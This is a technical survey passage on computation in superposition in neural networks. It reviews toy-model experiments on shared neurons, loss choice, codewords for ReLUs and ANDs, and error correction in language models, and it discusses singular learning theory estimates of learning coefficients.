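Circuits that do similar things may not need separate neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* gives the example of a model that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France. Both lookups return "Paris", so they could use the same neurons and effectively be one circuit. Bushnaq adds that he has rarely found more components than there are neurons in a layer in his early attempts to split the weights of models like GPT-2 small into independent components. If that holds up, these models may have far fewer independent circuits than the capacity formula allows, and less need to prevent interference between them.

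Circuits that feed one another are the most direct exception. The 2024 post notes that its small networks could run in series, with one taking another's output as its input. The connection between them carries a signal that the network has to preserve, so noise suppression can't weaken it. The first circuit's output is a mediating variable, as in the original modularity argument, and the connection reduces the number of free directions in the same way. The boundary between the two circuits may also be unclear. A commenter on the post asked what distinguishes two small networks in series from one deeper network. If the two always run together, it may make more sense to count them as a single circuit.

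## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

In the constructions described so far, people or algorithms chose the weights. Gradient descent may not find such weights, and a trained network that seems to compute more functions than it has neurons may be doing something else.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues produced the earliest trained example of computation in superposition, a small network trained to output the absolute value of each of its sparse features. Shi and colleagues point out that separate circuits would need two ReLUs per feature, one for each sign. The trained network instead shared neurons among features, and several neurons together produced each output. This establishes the mechanism only for the network that Elhage and colleagues inspected. Later experiments used tasks where it is easier to work out how well a network could do without sharing neurons.

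### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs. The target for each input x was x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried the input past the neurons to the output, so the neurons seemed to need to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

An active input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so outputting zero instead of its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6. Without sharing neurons, the network would have to do this for half the functions, giving an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, and its weights were similar across all 100 features.

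Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the residual connection. The network stored its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these directions overlap by about 0.03. Reading the inputs back out therefore mixes them slightly, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting the mixture. Bhagat and colleagues show that the neurons' task is equivalent to training a single layer on

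y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.083 on sparse inputs. When they replaced M with a random symmetric matrix, they reproduced the original results almost exactly. The loss fell steadily as the typical entry of M grew from zero to about 0.03, and rose again for larger entries. Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing term, then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to the level of the solution without sharing.

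An extra term can make a task easier, as a linear example with one neuron shows. Suppose the targets are x₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ + m·x₁, where the inputs are independent with mean zero and mean square 1. A single linear neuron can't produce both outputs exactly. If m is zero, its lowest possible total squared error is 1. If m is 0.1, the neuron can compute x₁ + x₂, which accounts for more of both targets, and the error falls to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. In general, mixing makes some combinations of inputs matter more than others, so a network with too few neurons can use them for the combinations that matter most.

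The trained weights fit this explanation. M determines a 50-dimensional subspace, and the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in it. Bhagat and colleagues also built a network from M alone, without training. Its loss was also below 0.083, though not as far below as the trained network's. They did not fully work out the trained solution. Still, their results show that neither a loss below the baseline nor equal treatment of the features is enough to establish computation in superposition.

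### Why squared error doesn't favour sharing

Without the mixing term, training produced the solution that computes half the functions and ignores the rest. The choice of loss helps explain why. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions and reads them out linearly. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. The table compares three arrangements, each with the best scale for its readings. Errors are summed over the three outputs and averaged over the three possible inputs.

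| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two features have a dimension each, the third is ignored | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One feature has its own dimension, the other two share one | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Three directions 120° apart | 1/3 | 1/27 |

In the last arrangement, the output is 2/3 for the active feature and −1/3 for each of the other two, so every output is wrong by 1/3. The average squared error is the same as if one output were wrong by 1 a third of the time. A fourth-power loss penalises large errors more heavily, so it is lower when the error is spread out.

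The tie in the middle column holds in general. When T features share D dimensions and one is active at a time, the linear readout with the lowest squared error projects onto a D-dimensional subspace of the T-dimensional output space. Its average error is (T − D)/T for any set of feature directions that spans the D dimensions. For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the error is 0.5 whether the network ignores half the features or stores them all with interference.

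Linsefors ran into this problem in her own experiments, where networks that should have needed superposition repeatedly stopped using it. In July 2026, she and a colleague trained linear networks to store three to five features in two dimensions. With squared error and one active feature, the features' directions followed no consistent pattern, and some nearly coincided. The directions formed a consistent pattern when the loss used the fourth power of the error instead.

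Squared error can still produce superposition if something else in the setup favors it. The pentagon network was trained on squared error, but a bias and a ReLU after its readings removed much of the interference. In the task with 50 neurons, the ReLUs come before the readings, and nothing removes interference from the outputs. A commenter on the June 2025 version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* had already suggested using a loss that penalizes outlying errors more.

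### Training on the fourth power of the error

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made that change. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons on 100 inputs that were each active 2% of the time. The network again computed half the functions when trained with squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

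They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by the mean error. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the low ratio is not specific to an exponent of four.

The best comparison network without superposition computed half the functions exactly and added a constant to the other outputs. Its loss was about 26 times as high as the trained network's. Because the loss raises errors to the fourth power, this corresponds to errors about 2.3 times as large. The task has no mixing term that could explain this gap.

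In this solution, the weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input has a large weight to five to seven neurons, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this set of neurons the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When one input is 1 and the others are zero, the neurons in its codeword receive about 0.34, while the others receive about −0.02 and stay silent. If the input is −1 instead, the codeword neurons stay silent and the others receive only about 0.02. A positive input therefore produces a clear pattern and a negative one almost nothing, as a ReLU requires. The output weights detect this pattern. An input whose codeword shares one neuron with the active input's codeword gets a weak false signal, because most of its codeword is silent.

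To check that the choice of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed one input's activation values on another input's codeword neurons. They did this for every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, and the strongest output always belonged to the input whose codeword neurons they had used.

They then rebuilt the network from the codewords and three numbers: one value for the large weights, one for the small weights, and one scale for the output weights. They computed the output weights from the input weights with a standard formula for approximately inverting a matrix. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. The best hand-designed set of codewords gave 1.12 times the trained loss, so the particular codewords hardly mattered. Designed codes that had not been adjusted to reduce overlaps gave between 1.67 and 1.90 times the trained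 loss, which shows that keeping overlaps small did matter.

The trained network also shrinks its outputs, so an active positive input comes out at about 0.81 of its true value. This reduces the false signals on the many inactive outputs but adds a small error to the active ones.

This is strong evidence that training can find computation in superposition, at least for one layer and a very simple function. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that Gibson, working at the same time, found similar binary codes in a network trained to identify which of its inputs were active. In a larger version of their own task, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but they did not check the mechanism. They leave open whether deeper networks find such codes and learn to correct errors between layers.

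### How much better than random is the learned code?

Borobia and colleagues compared the two losses in 400 small trained networks. For each feature, they also calculated a limit on how many features can be active at once. Below that limit, some linear threshold rule for detecting the feature always works. The table gives the limit for the worst feature in networks with twice as many features as neurons.

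| Neurons | Squared error | Fourth power | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

With squared error, at least one feature becomes unreadable as soon as two features can be active. With the fourth power of the error, all the features stay readable in denser inputs, but untrained random weights provide most of this benefit. The trained code's advantage also shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so the largest networks may have needed more training.

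In the networks trained on the fourth power, the mean squared interference was within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum, but random weights came within 2%, so low interference is only weak evidence that training arranged the weights carefully. Both figures describe the signals before the ReLU, so they reflect how well the network stores which features are active more than how accurately it computes with them.

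### Dense circuits for pairwise AND

The codewords use about 11% of the neurons for each function. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on a different task and found that every function used every neuron. The main version had 1,000 neurons and 100 binary inputs, three of them active at a time. A linear readout had to produce the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs.

Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore divide into four groups by the weights they give those inputs. The next table gives each group's outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

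| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for input 1, −0.25 for input 2 | −0.25 for input 1, 0.1 for input 2 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Input 1 only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and multiplying by four gives the AND. Other active inputs disturb each neuron, but the readout averages over hundreds of neurons, so much of the disturbance cancels. Other combinations of the same four columns give every other function of the two inputs.

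The networks kept this dense arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give every AND its own. Newgas offers two reasons. Averaging over more neurons reduces the error when few inputs are active. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, and spreading a computation over more neurons reduces it. For example, one output weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, but ten weights of 0.1 that together do the same job have a total penalty of 0.1.

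Newgas estimates, from an approximate error analysis, that dense connections give smaller errors than the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues when the number of active inputs is small compared with √d/log²m, for d neurons and m inputs. This result is about large networks and doesn't settle the case he trained. With 1,000 neurons, 100 inputs and natural logarithms, the expression is about 1.5, which is less than the three active inputs. The sparse construction also wouldn't be very sparse at this size, because it would connect each neuron to about 67% of the inputs. With a million neurons, that share would fall to about 2%.

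It is also unclear how much of the computation the network learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues likewise found that a random layer already makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout had up to 10,000 outputs and no limit on its parameters, so it could extract functions that a real next layer might be too small to read.

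### What decides between sparse and dense sharing?

The number of neurons each function uses affects how well circuits could keep separate free directions. A change to one weight affects every function if each function uses all the neurons, but only some functions if each uses a few. Linsefors and Bushnaq predicted that circuits in deep networks would be sparse, because each active neuron lets noise through.

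Linsefors tested the effect of noise by training networks to hold more tiny circuits than they had neurons, with one or very few circuits active at once. Adding noise to the inputs made each circuit use far fewer neurons, as she had expected. But the networks used almost as few neurons as possible and did not keep the circuits distinguishable. She had trained them on squared error, which does not favour superposition, so nothing counteracted the effect of the noise. The experiment supports the claim that noise favours sparse connections, but it doesn't show that the result is sparse superposition.

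| Experiment | Loss | Noise added to inputs | Neurons used by each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ReLUs, 50 neurons | Squared error | No | One, with half the functions ignored |
| 100 ReLUs, 50 neurons | Fourth power | No | 5 to 7 |
| 4,950 ANDs, 1,000 neurons | Weighted squared error | No | All |
| Many tiny circuits | Squared error | Yes | Close to the minimum |

The weighting in the third row probably explains why squared error did not lead to ignored functions there. With three active inputs, 3 pairs have both inputs active, 291 have one and 4,656 have none. Newgas gave the three cases equal total weight, so a missed AND counted 97 times as much as a false signal on a pair with one active input, and 1,552 times as much as one on a pair with none. Ignoring a function therefore added a lot to the loss, while many small false signals added little.

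Noise and active inputs have similar effects on a neuron with dense connections. If each of 100 inputs carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise disturbs a neuron about as much as 100 × 0.3² = 9 extra active inputs. Adding the three inputs that are actually active makes 12, and Newgas found that his networks began to abandon the dense circuit at ten. In a layer with a million features, noise of 0.01 on each would have about the same effect as 100 active inputs.

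By this rough estimate, dense sharing suits a first layer with clean inputs better than deeper layers, where interference reaches every feature. But the networks that stopped using the dense circuit did not switch to a sparse one. Some added the two inputs together and scaled the result, which doesn't compute an AND. A clearer test would repeat Linsefors's experiment with a loss that favours superposition.

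Weight decay can also have different effects depending on the task. It favours spreading one computation over many neurons, as in Newgas's networks. In the storage networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, however, stronger weight decay reduced superposition because the network represented fewer features.

### Storage in language models

In language models, researchers can't count the functions a layer computes, as they can in these small tasks. Most available measurements concern storage.

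*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. A language model's final matrix contains one direction for each token, and the study measured the overlaps between these directions in four families of models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell at a similar rate, in proportion to m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

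Some overlap is unavoidable because the models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m. The measurement therefore shows that the models store their output tokens in superposition, with about as much interference as random directions would produce. It doesn't show how many functions the layers before the final matrix compute.

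Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to count the features inside a layer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a larger dictionary. They then calculate each direction's share pᵢ of the total activity and define the number of effective features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

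If four features have equal shares of the activity, F is 4, and a layer with two neurons has F/N = 2 effective features per neuron. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6. So rare features add little to the count, even though their rarity makes superposition possible.

In toy networks with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the number of effective features per neuron was highest in the early layers of neurons and then declined. Small networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more than about one effective feature per neuron, even when compressed, so a network can do a good deal of computation without superposition. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these networks didn't use superposition because their inputs weren't sparse.

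The count depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features. It measures activity, not the functions that produce it, so two effective features per neuron could mean that the layer computed both, or that it received one from an earlier layer and passed it on.

Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 dictionaries of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders for language models. All 40 had more interference than the same number of random directions in the same dimension, with the excess ranging from 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had interference within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum in all ten layers tested. The extra interference therefore seems to reflect what the model learned, though this control covers only one model. These measurements again describe how the features are arranged and don't show how the network computes them.

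### Evidence of error correction in language models

The experiments on error correction come closer to testing computation, because they change a model's activations and measure how later layers respond. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* found that six models respond more strongly to directions that are probably features than to mixtures of those directions. For each pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activations at layer 2 and found the angle at which the effect near the end of the model crossed a threshold, both for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two.

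They modelled the response as a function of w₁|a₁|^p + w₂|a₂|^p, where a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of change along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, an even mixture of the two directions needs the same total change as either direction alone to produce the same response. If p is higher, the mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as much. This factor is at most about 1.41, reached when the model responds only to the larger of the two components.

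The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. The last column applies the formula to the median exponent.

| Kind of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra change needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched sentences | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
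| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The differences between unrelated texts are the strictest control, because they come from real activations and lack only a shared concept. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the matched-sentence directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

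The difference between 2 and 2.3 matters in principle. When p is 2, the response is a quadratic function of the change, which can't single out more directions than the layer has dimensions. Protecting many overlapping features from interference therefore requires p to be greater than 2.

To see what exponent to expect, they applied the same test to a small network that removes noise from its inputs, with 1,024 neurons and between 4 and 16 times as many features. Its true feature directions gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, so an even mixture needed about 12% to 15% more change. Tilting the directions until their overlap with the true ones was about 0.8 lowered the exponent to between 2.3 and 2.6. The low exponents in language models could therefore come from imperfect guesses about the features or from weak error correction in the models, and the experiment doesn't show which.

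A high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva later applied the test to directions that Anthropic researchers had obtained with a method called the J-lens, this time in the model Qwen3.6-27B. The test gave no sign that the model treated these directions specially. He concluded that they probably don't match its features, though this depends on how reliable the test is.

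In a post about the experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say that they can't show directly that computation in superposition happens, but they regard error correction as something it requires. A model that only stored features in superposition would also benefit from removing interference before using them, so error correction is compatible with both storage alone and computation in superposition. The models might also resist small changes for another reason, such as normal activations occupying a limited region of the space and later layers pulling any nearby point back into it.

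*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* provides some independent evidence that layers undo part of each other's work. It reports that in five of seven major families of open models, layers partly correct the output of the layer before them on nearly all tokens. The correction acts on a small subspace, while the layer strengthens other parts of the signal. The study suggests that a layer may write several candidate features and the next layer may remove the unsuitable ones. This could remove interference between circuits, but it could equally remove correctly computed features that don't fit the context.

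## Does superposition raise the measured learning coefficient?

We can't tell whether sharing neurons makes a network more or less degenerate just from the fact that it shares them. For storage, we have an exact answer for one small network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates learning coefficients for the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with two hidden dimensions and six features. In this version, exactly one feature is active on each input, with a strength between 0 and 1.

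### Six arrows in a plane

The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It has 18 parameters, 12 in W and six in b. The best solutions arrange the features' arrows as regular polygons. Every feature has an arrow in the 6-gon, but one feature has none in the 5-gon, and the network always outputs zero for it.

| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon with a constant guess for the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
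| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Counting free directions gives the same coefficients. In the 6-gon, the only free change is to rotate all the arrows together. The other 17 directions raise the loss, so λ is 17/2. In the 5-gon, the unused feature has two entries in W and one bias. The bias can take any negative value, and the two entries can vary as long as they stay small, because the negative biases of the other features suppress weak signals. These three additional free directions leave 14 that raise the loss, so λ is 7.

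Each extra feature therefore adds 3/2 to λ. The pattern continues to the 7-gon, with λ = 10, and the 8-gon, with λ = 11.5. Sharing two dimensions does not reduce the amount each feature adds. The behavioural loss that Bushnaq and colleagues use would give the same values, because the free directions are exactly those that leave every output unchanged.

The middle row of the table shows how little λ depends on what a parameter is for. In that row, the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, the feature's average value. This requires one exact bias and two weights of exactly zero, so a constant guess adds as much to λ as a sixth arrow.

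Interference affects the loss instead. Chen and colleagues give formulas for the loss with any number of features, and the next table applies them to eight features.

| Features with an arrow, out of eight | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.1349 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 0.1195 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.1145 |
| 8 | 11.5 | 0.1155 |

Each added arrow raises λ by the same amount, but the benefit shrinks as the plane fills up, and the eighth arrow makes both numbers worse.

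### Would separate features cost less?

The 4-gon is a useful comparison because its features share dimensions without interfering. Its arrows form a cross, so neighbours are perpendicular, and the ReLU removes the negative readings between opposite arrows. With four features in total, the loss is exactly zero.

All four biases are also zero, so many readings sit exactly at the corner of the ReLU, where a push has an effect in only one of the two directions. The loss therefore has no single second derivative at this point, and Chen and colleagues list four values of λ (4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5) for different directions of approach.

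The volume definition gives a learning coefficient of 5.5. For the loss to stay low, the four lengths must stay close to 1 and the four biases close to 0. No angle between neighbours can fall much below 90°, and because the four angles add up to 360°, none can rise much above it either. This constrains three independent angles, for a total of 11 constrained quantities, and the coefficient is half that number. The result fits the pattern of the larger polygons, so the lack of interference does not lower the coefficient.

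Representing two or three features adds less to the learning coefficient. The angles between them can vary as long as they are at least 90°, so only the lengths and biases are constrained. The table compares networks that have an arrow for every feature.

| Number of features | Constraints | λ | λ per feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 5.5 | 1.38 | 0 |
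| 5 | 14 | 7 | 1.40 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 17 | 8.5 | 1.42 | 0.048 |

So crowding raises λ in this model by about 40% per feature, because the arrows can no longer turn independently. Three features in a plane are already in superposition, but they don't yet show this increase.

A network with six hidden dimensions could fit all six arrows at angles of 90° or more to each other. By the same count, its λ would be 6, lower than the 6-gon's 8.5, even though it has 42 parameters and the 6-gon's network has 18.

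This ranking depends on only one feature being active at a time. If any two features can be active together, an angle above 90° between their arrows is no longer harmless, because one feature reduces the other's reading. All 15 pairs of arrows must then be exactly perpendicular, which raises the wider network's λ to 13.5. The narrow network's λ can't exceed 8.5 on any inputs, because it has only 17 directions that can matter. If features rarely occur together, the extra constraints count only at fine loss resolutions.

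### How much data justifies a sixth arrow?

A Bayesian learner assigns more probability to the 5-gon when it has little data, and to the 6-gon once there is enough data for its lower loss to outweigh its higher λ. Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at about 600 data points. When they sampled parameter settings from the posterior, the 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 data points.

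The agreement may be partly luck. Their probability model uses half the squared error, but their calculation of the switching point uses all of it. With the factor of ½, the 6-gon wins when

½ × 0.02055 × n > 1.5 log n + 2.75.

The number on the left is the difference in loss from the first table, and 1.5 is the difference in λ. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, which favours small parameters. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases, so the prior gives it less weight.

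| Error used in the calculation | Switch without the prior term | Switch with the prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

If the sampling used the probability model as printed, the corrected prediction is about twice the observed value, which is still reasonable for a formula meant for very large n. The formula also omits other constant terms, which could explain the difference if together they favoured the 6-gon by about 6. The values of λ don't depend on the factor of ½, because rescaling the loss doesn't change how fast the volume shrinks.

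### Loss and complexity during training

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent. They started one set of runs close to a 4-gon, and a larger set of 400 runs from parameter settings sampled from the posterior for 100 data points. The loss stayed level for long periods between sudden drops, and each level matched a solution they had identified. The estimated λ rose at each drop. The table shows a typical run, with estimates of λ that they made separately at each solution.

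| Features with an arrow | Loss | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.153 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 7.7 |

So gradient descent moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to more complex, accurate ones, as a Bayesian learner does when it gets more data. Chen and colleagues propose that every such transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. The match is incomplete, because they never saw training move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the 6-gon has the lower loss and a Bayesian learner with 1,000 data points gives it more probability.

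The last step in the table is also uncertain. With four arrows and zero biases, nothing suppresses weak signals from the unused features, so their weights must stay at zero. Counting these constraints gives λ = 8 for the solution in the middle row. The exact value for the 5-gon is 7, so by this count λ falls at the last step, and the estimate of 5.8 is too low.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether free energy also predicts how long a transition takes. He used a rule from chemistry in which the time depends exponentially on an energy difference. In 60 runs of the toy model, the fitted line sloped upwards or downwards depending on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. This has no bearing on the exact coefficients, which don't depend on the speed of training.

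### How reliable are the estimates?

For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from a trained solution, they repeatedly take small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, and record how far the loss rises on average. The estimate is

λ̂ = n × (average loss of the samples − loss of the solution) / log n.

If many directions are free, the noise mostly moves the network along them, the loss rises little, and the estimate is low.

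The samples have to stay near the solution they started from. With n = 5,000 and λ = 8.5, the average rise in loss should be about 0.014, which is not much smaller than the difference of 0.021 between the 5-gon and the 6-gon. If the noise carries the network to a better solution, the average loss falls and the estimate can be negative. Chen and colleagues saw this happen, so they chose step sizes by hand for each group of solutions and discarded runs in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point.

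This kind of correction requires already knowing the solution's loss and roughly what to expect. The corrected estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon and 9.0 for the 6-gon, compared with exact values of 7 and 8.5. Chen and colleagues trust the ranking of solutions more than the individual estimates, but the count for four arrows suggests that even the ranking can be wrong for solutions with a high loss.

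Larger models with known learning coefficients show errors in the other direction. Lakkapragada trained two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units, for which theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². His fitted curve had the right shape, but its two coefficients were about 13% and 14% too low.

His estimates for polynomials were also below the theoretical value, which is about half the degree. A likely reason is that he limited the inputs to a short interval, where high powers barely affect the output. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x¹⁰ is never more than 0.001, so its coefficient can change a lot before the loss rises noticeably. For degrees of 500 or more, his 500 data points also can't determine all the coefficients. He suggests that the short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but that can't be exactly right, because two different polynomials can't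 agree on a whole interval.

### Computation spread over many neurons

The polygon model stores features and does almost no computation. A network trained on modular addition is closer to the kind of network that the modularity argument is about. It receives two whole numbers below a prime p and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Networks often memorise the training examples first and find a general method much later, a delay known as grokking.

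Lakkapragada notes that a 2023 hackathon project found that λ grows linearly with p in networks that generalise. In that project, networks trained with p = 53 learned between four and seven separate circuits, but their λ estimates differed by only about 10%. If each circuit had its own constraints and all of them mattered, λ should have increased with the number of circuits. But the circuits were redundant, so this result may not apply to circuits that do different things.

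Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a formula for networks with K neurons that square their inputs:

λ = ½K(3p − 1).

Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the output unchanged, so each neuron has one free direction and 3p − 1 effective parameters. With p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the network has 162,816 weights and 161,792 effective parameters. The formula assumes that the neurons have no special relationship to each other. If several neurons are duplicates, λ can be lower.

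In their experiments, the final estimates grew linearly with both p and K, although networks of every width they tried eventually generalised. The extra neurons in a wide network were therefore not simply redundant. In Matveev and colleagues' student networks, by contrast, extra neurons added few effective directions once the network was wide enough. Spreading a computation over more neurons evidently raises the effective parameter count in some networks but not all.

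Cullen and colleagues also tracked λ during training in 100 runs. λ rose to a peak and then fell while the network learned to generalise, although training accuracy hardly changed. This supports the idea that the general method is more degenerate than memorisation.

Their formulas don't predict this fall. For p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the formula for memorisation gives at most 27,136, while the one for the general method gives 80,896. These values aren't comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the incoming weights fixed and leaves out their contribution. The fall is an experimental finding that still needs a calculation that treats the weights the same way for both methods.

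These networks also don't need superposition, since they have 1,024 neurons and only 53 outputs. A more direct test could use the 50-neuron network that computes 100 ReLUs. It would estimate λ for the solution that shares neurons and for the one that computes only half the functions, using the same architecture and behavioural loss.

### A limit that is out of reach

Exact coefficients describe what happens as the loss resolution becomes infinitely fine. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that in most networks this limit is irrelevant at any realistic amount of data. (SLT stands for singular learning theory.)

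The post's example is a network with one input, one output, 128 hidden neurons and no biases, so it has 256 parameters. The neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and the network's task is to output zero for every input. Setting the 128 outgoing weights to zero achieves this whatever the incoming weights are, and the exact λ is 64.

To see when that value applies, the post writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves that wiggle more as their degree increases. When the inputs follow a normal distribution, the loss is the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients shrink so quickly that the higher-degree curves affect the loss only at extremely fine resolutions. With a realistic amount of data, the network behaves as if it had only a few parameters.

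The number of curves that matter grows with the square of log n. If four matter with 10,000 data points, then for 128 to matter, log n would have to be √32, or about 5.7, times as large, which requires more than 10²² data points. The post reports a sampling experiment in which λ̂ grew roughly as the square of log n, consistent with this argument, but cautions that such measurements are delicate.

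This criticism barely affects the polygon results. The post makes an exception for models with around 20 parameters, and the polygon network has 18. Estimates for this network at 5,000 data points were already close to the exact values, and the switch to the 6-gon happened within about a factor of two of the predicted sample size. The exact limit is much less reliable for networks with thousands of parameters or more.

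The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that the theory works best when there is a clear gap between parameters that matter and parameters that don't. Its example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's components typically decline gradually in strength, so treating the weak ones as exactly zero gives the wrong free energy. Superposition may well cause the same problem, because overlapping circuits affect each other in many small ways.

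The same post describes a different theory of modular addition, in which each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy and no singularity is involved. That theory also predicts growth in proportion to the number of neurons, so the linear growth that Cullen and colleagues measured doesn't confirm their exact formula.

The definition of λ(ε) that Bushnaq and colleagues use still holds, since it applies at a chosen resolution. But a comparison between two large networks has to state that resolution, because the ranking can change with it. Suppose one solution has ten parameters that strongly affect the loss, and a second has four such parameters plus 20 weak ones, each of which can raise the loss by at most 0.0001. At ε = 0.01, λ is 5 for the first solution and about 2 for the second. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the weak parameters count in full, and λ is 5 for the first and 12 for the second.

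## Can separate modules be found when neurons are shared?

Circuits that share neurons may still form separate modules if the network is divided in some other way. The argument of Bushnaq and colleagues requires parts that barely affect one another, but those parts could be directions in activation space or pieces of the weight matrices instead of groups of neurons. One could then count free directions part by part, as before.

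### When do neurons specialise?

Some networks need no other description because each neuron already responds to a single variable. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when this happens in a simple linear network. The network encodes several variables in neurons whose activations can't be negative, and a linear readout has to recover the variables exactly. They looked for the network that does this with the least energy, defined as the mean squared activation plus a penalty on the weights.

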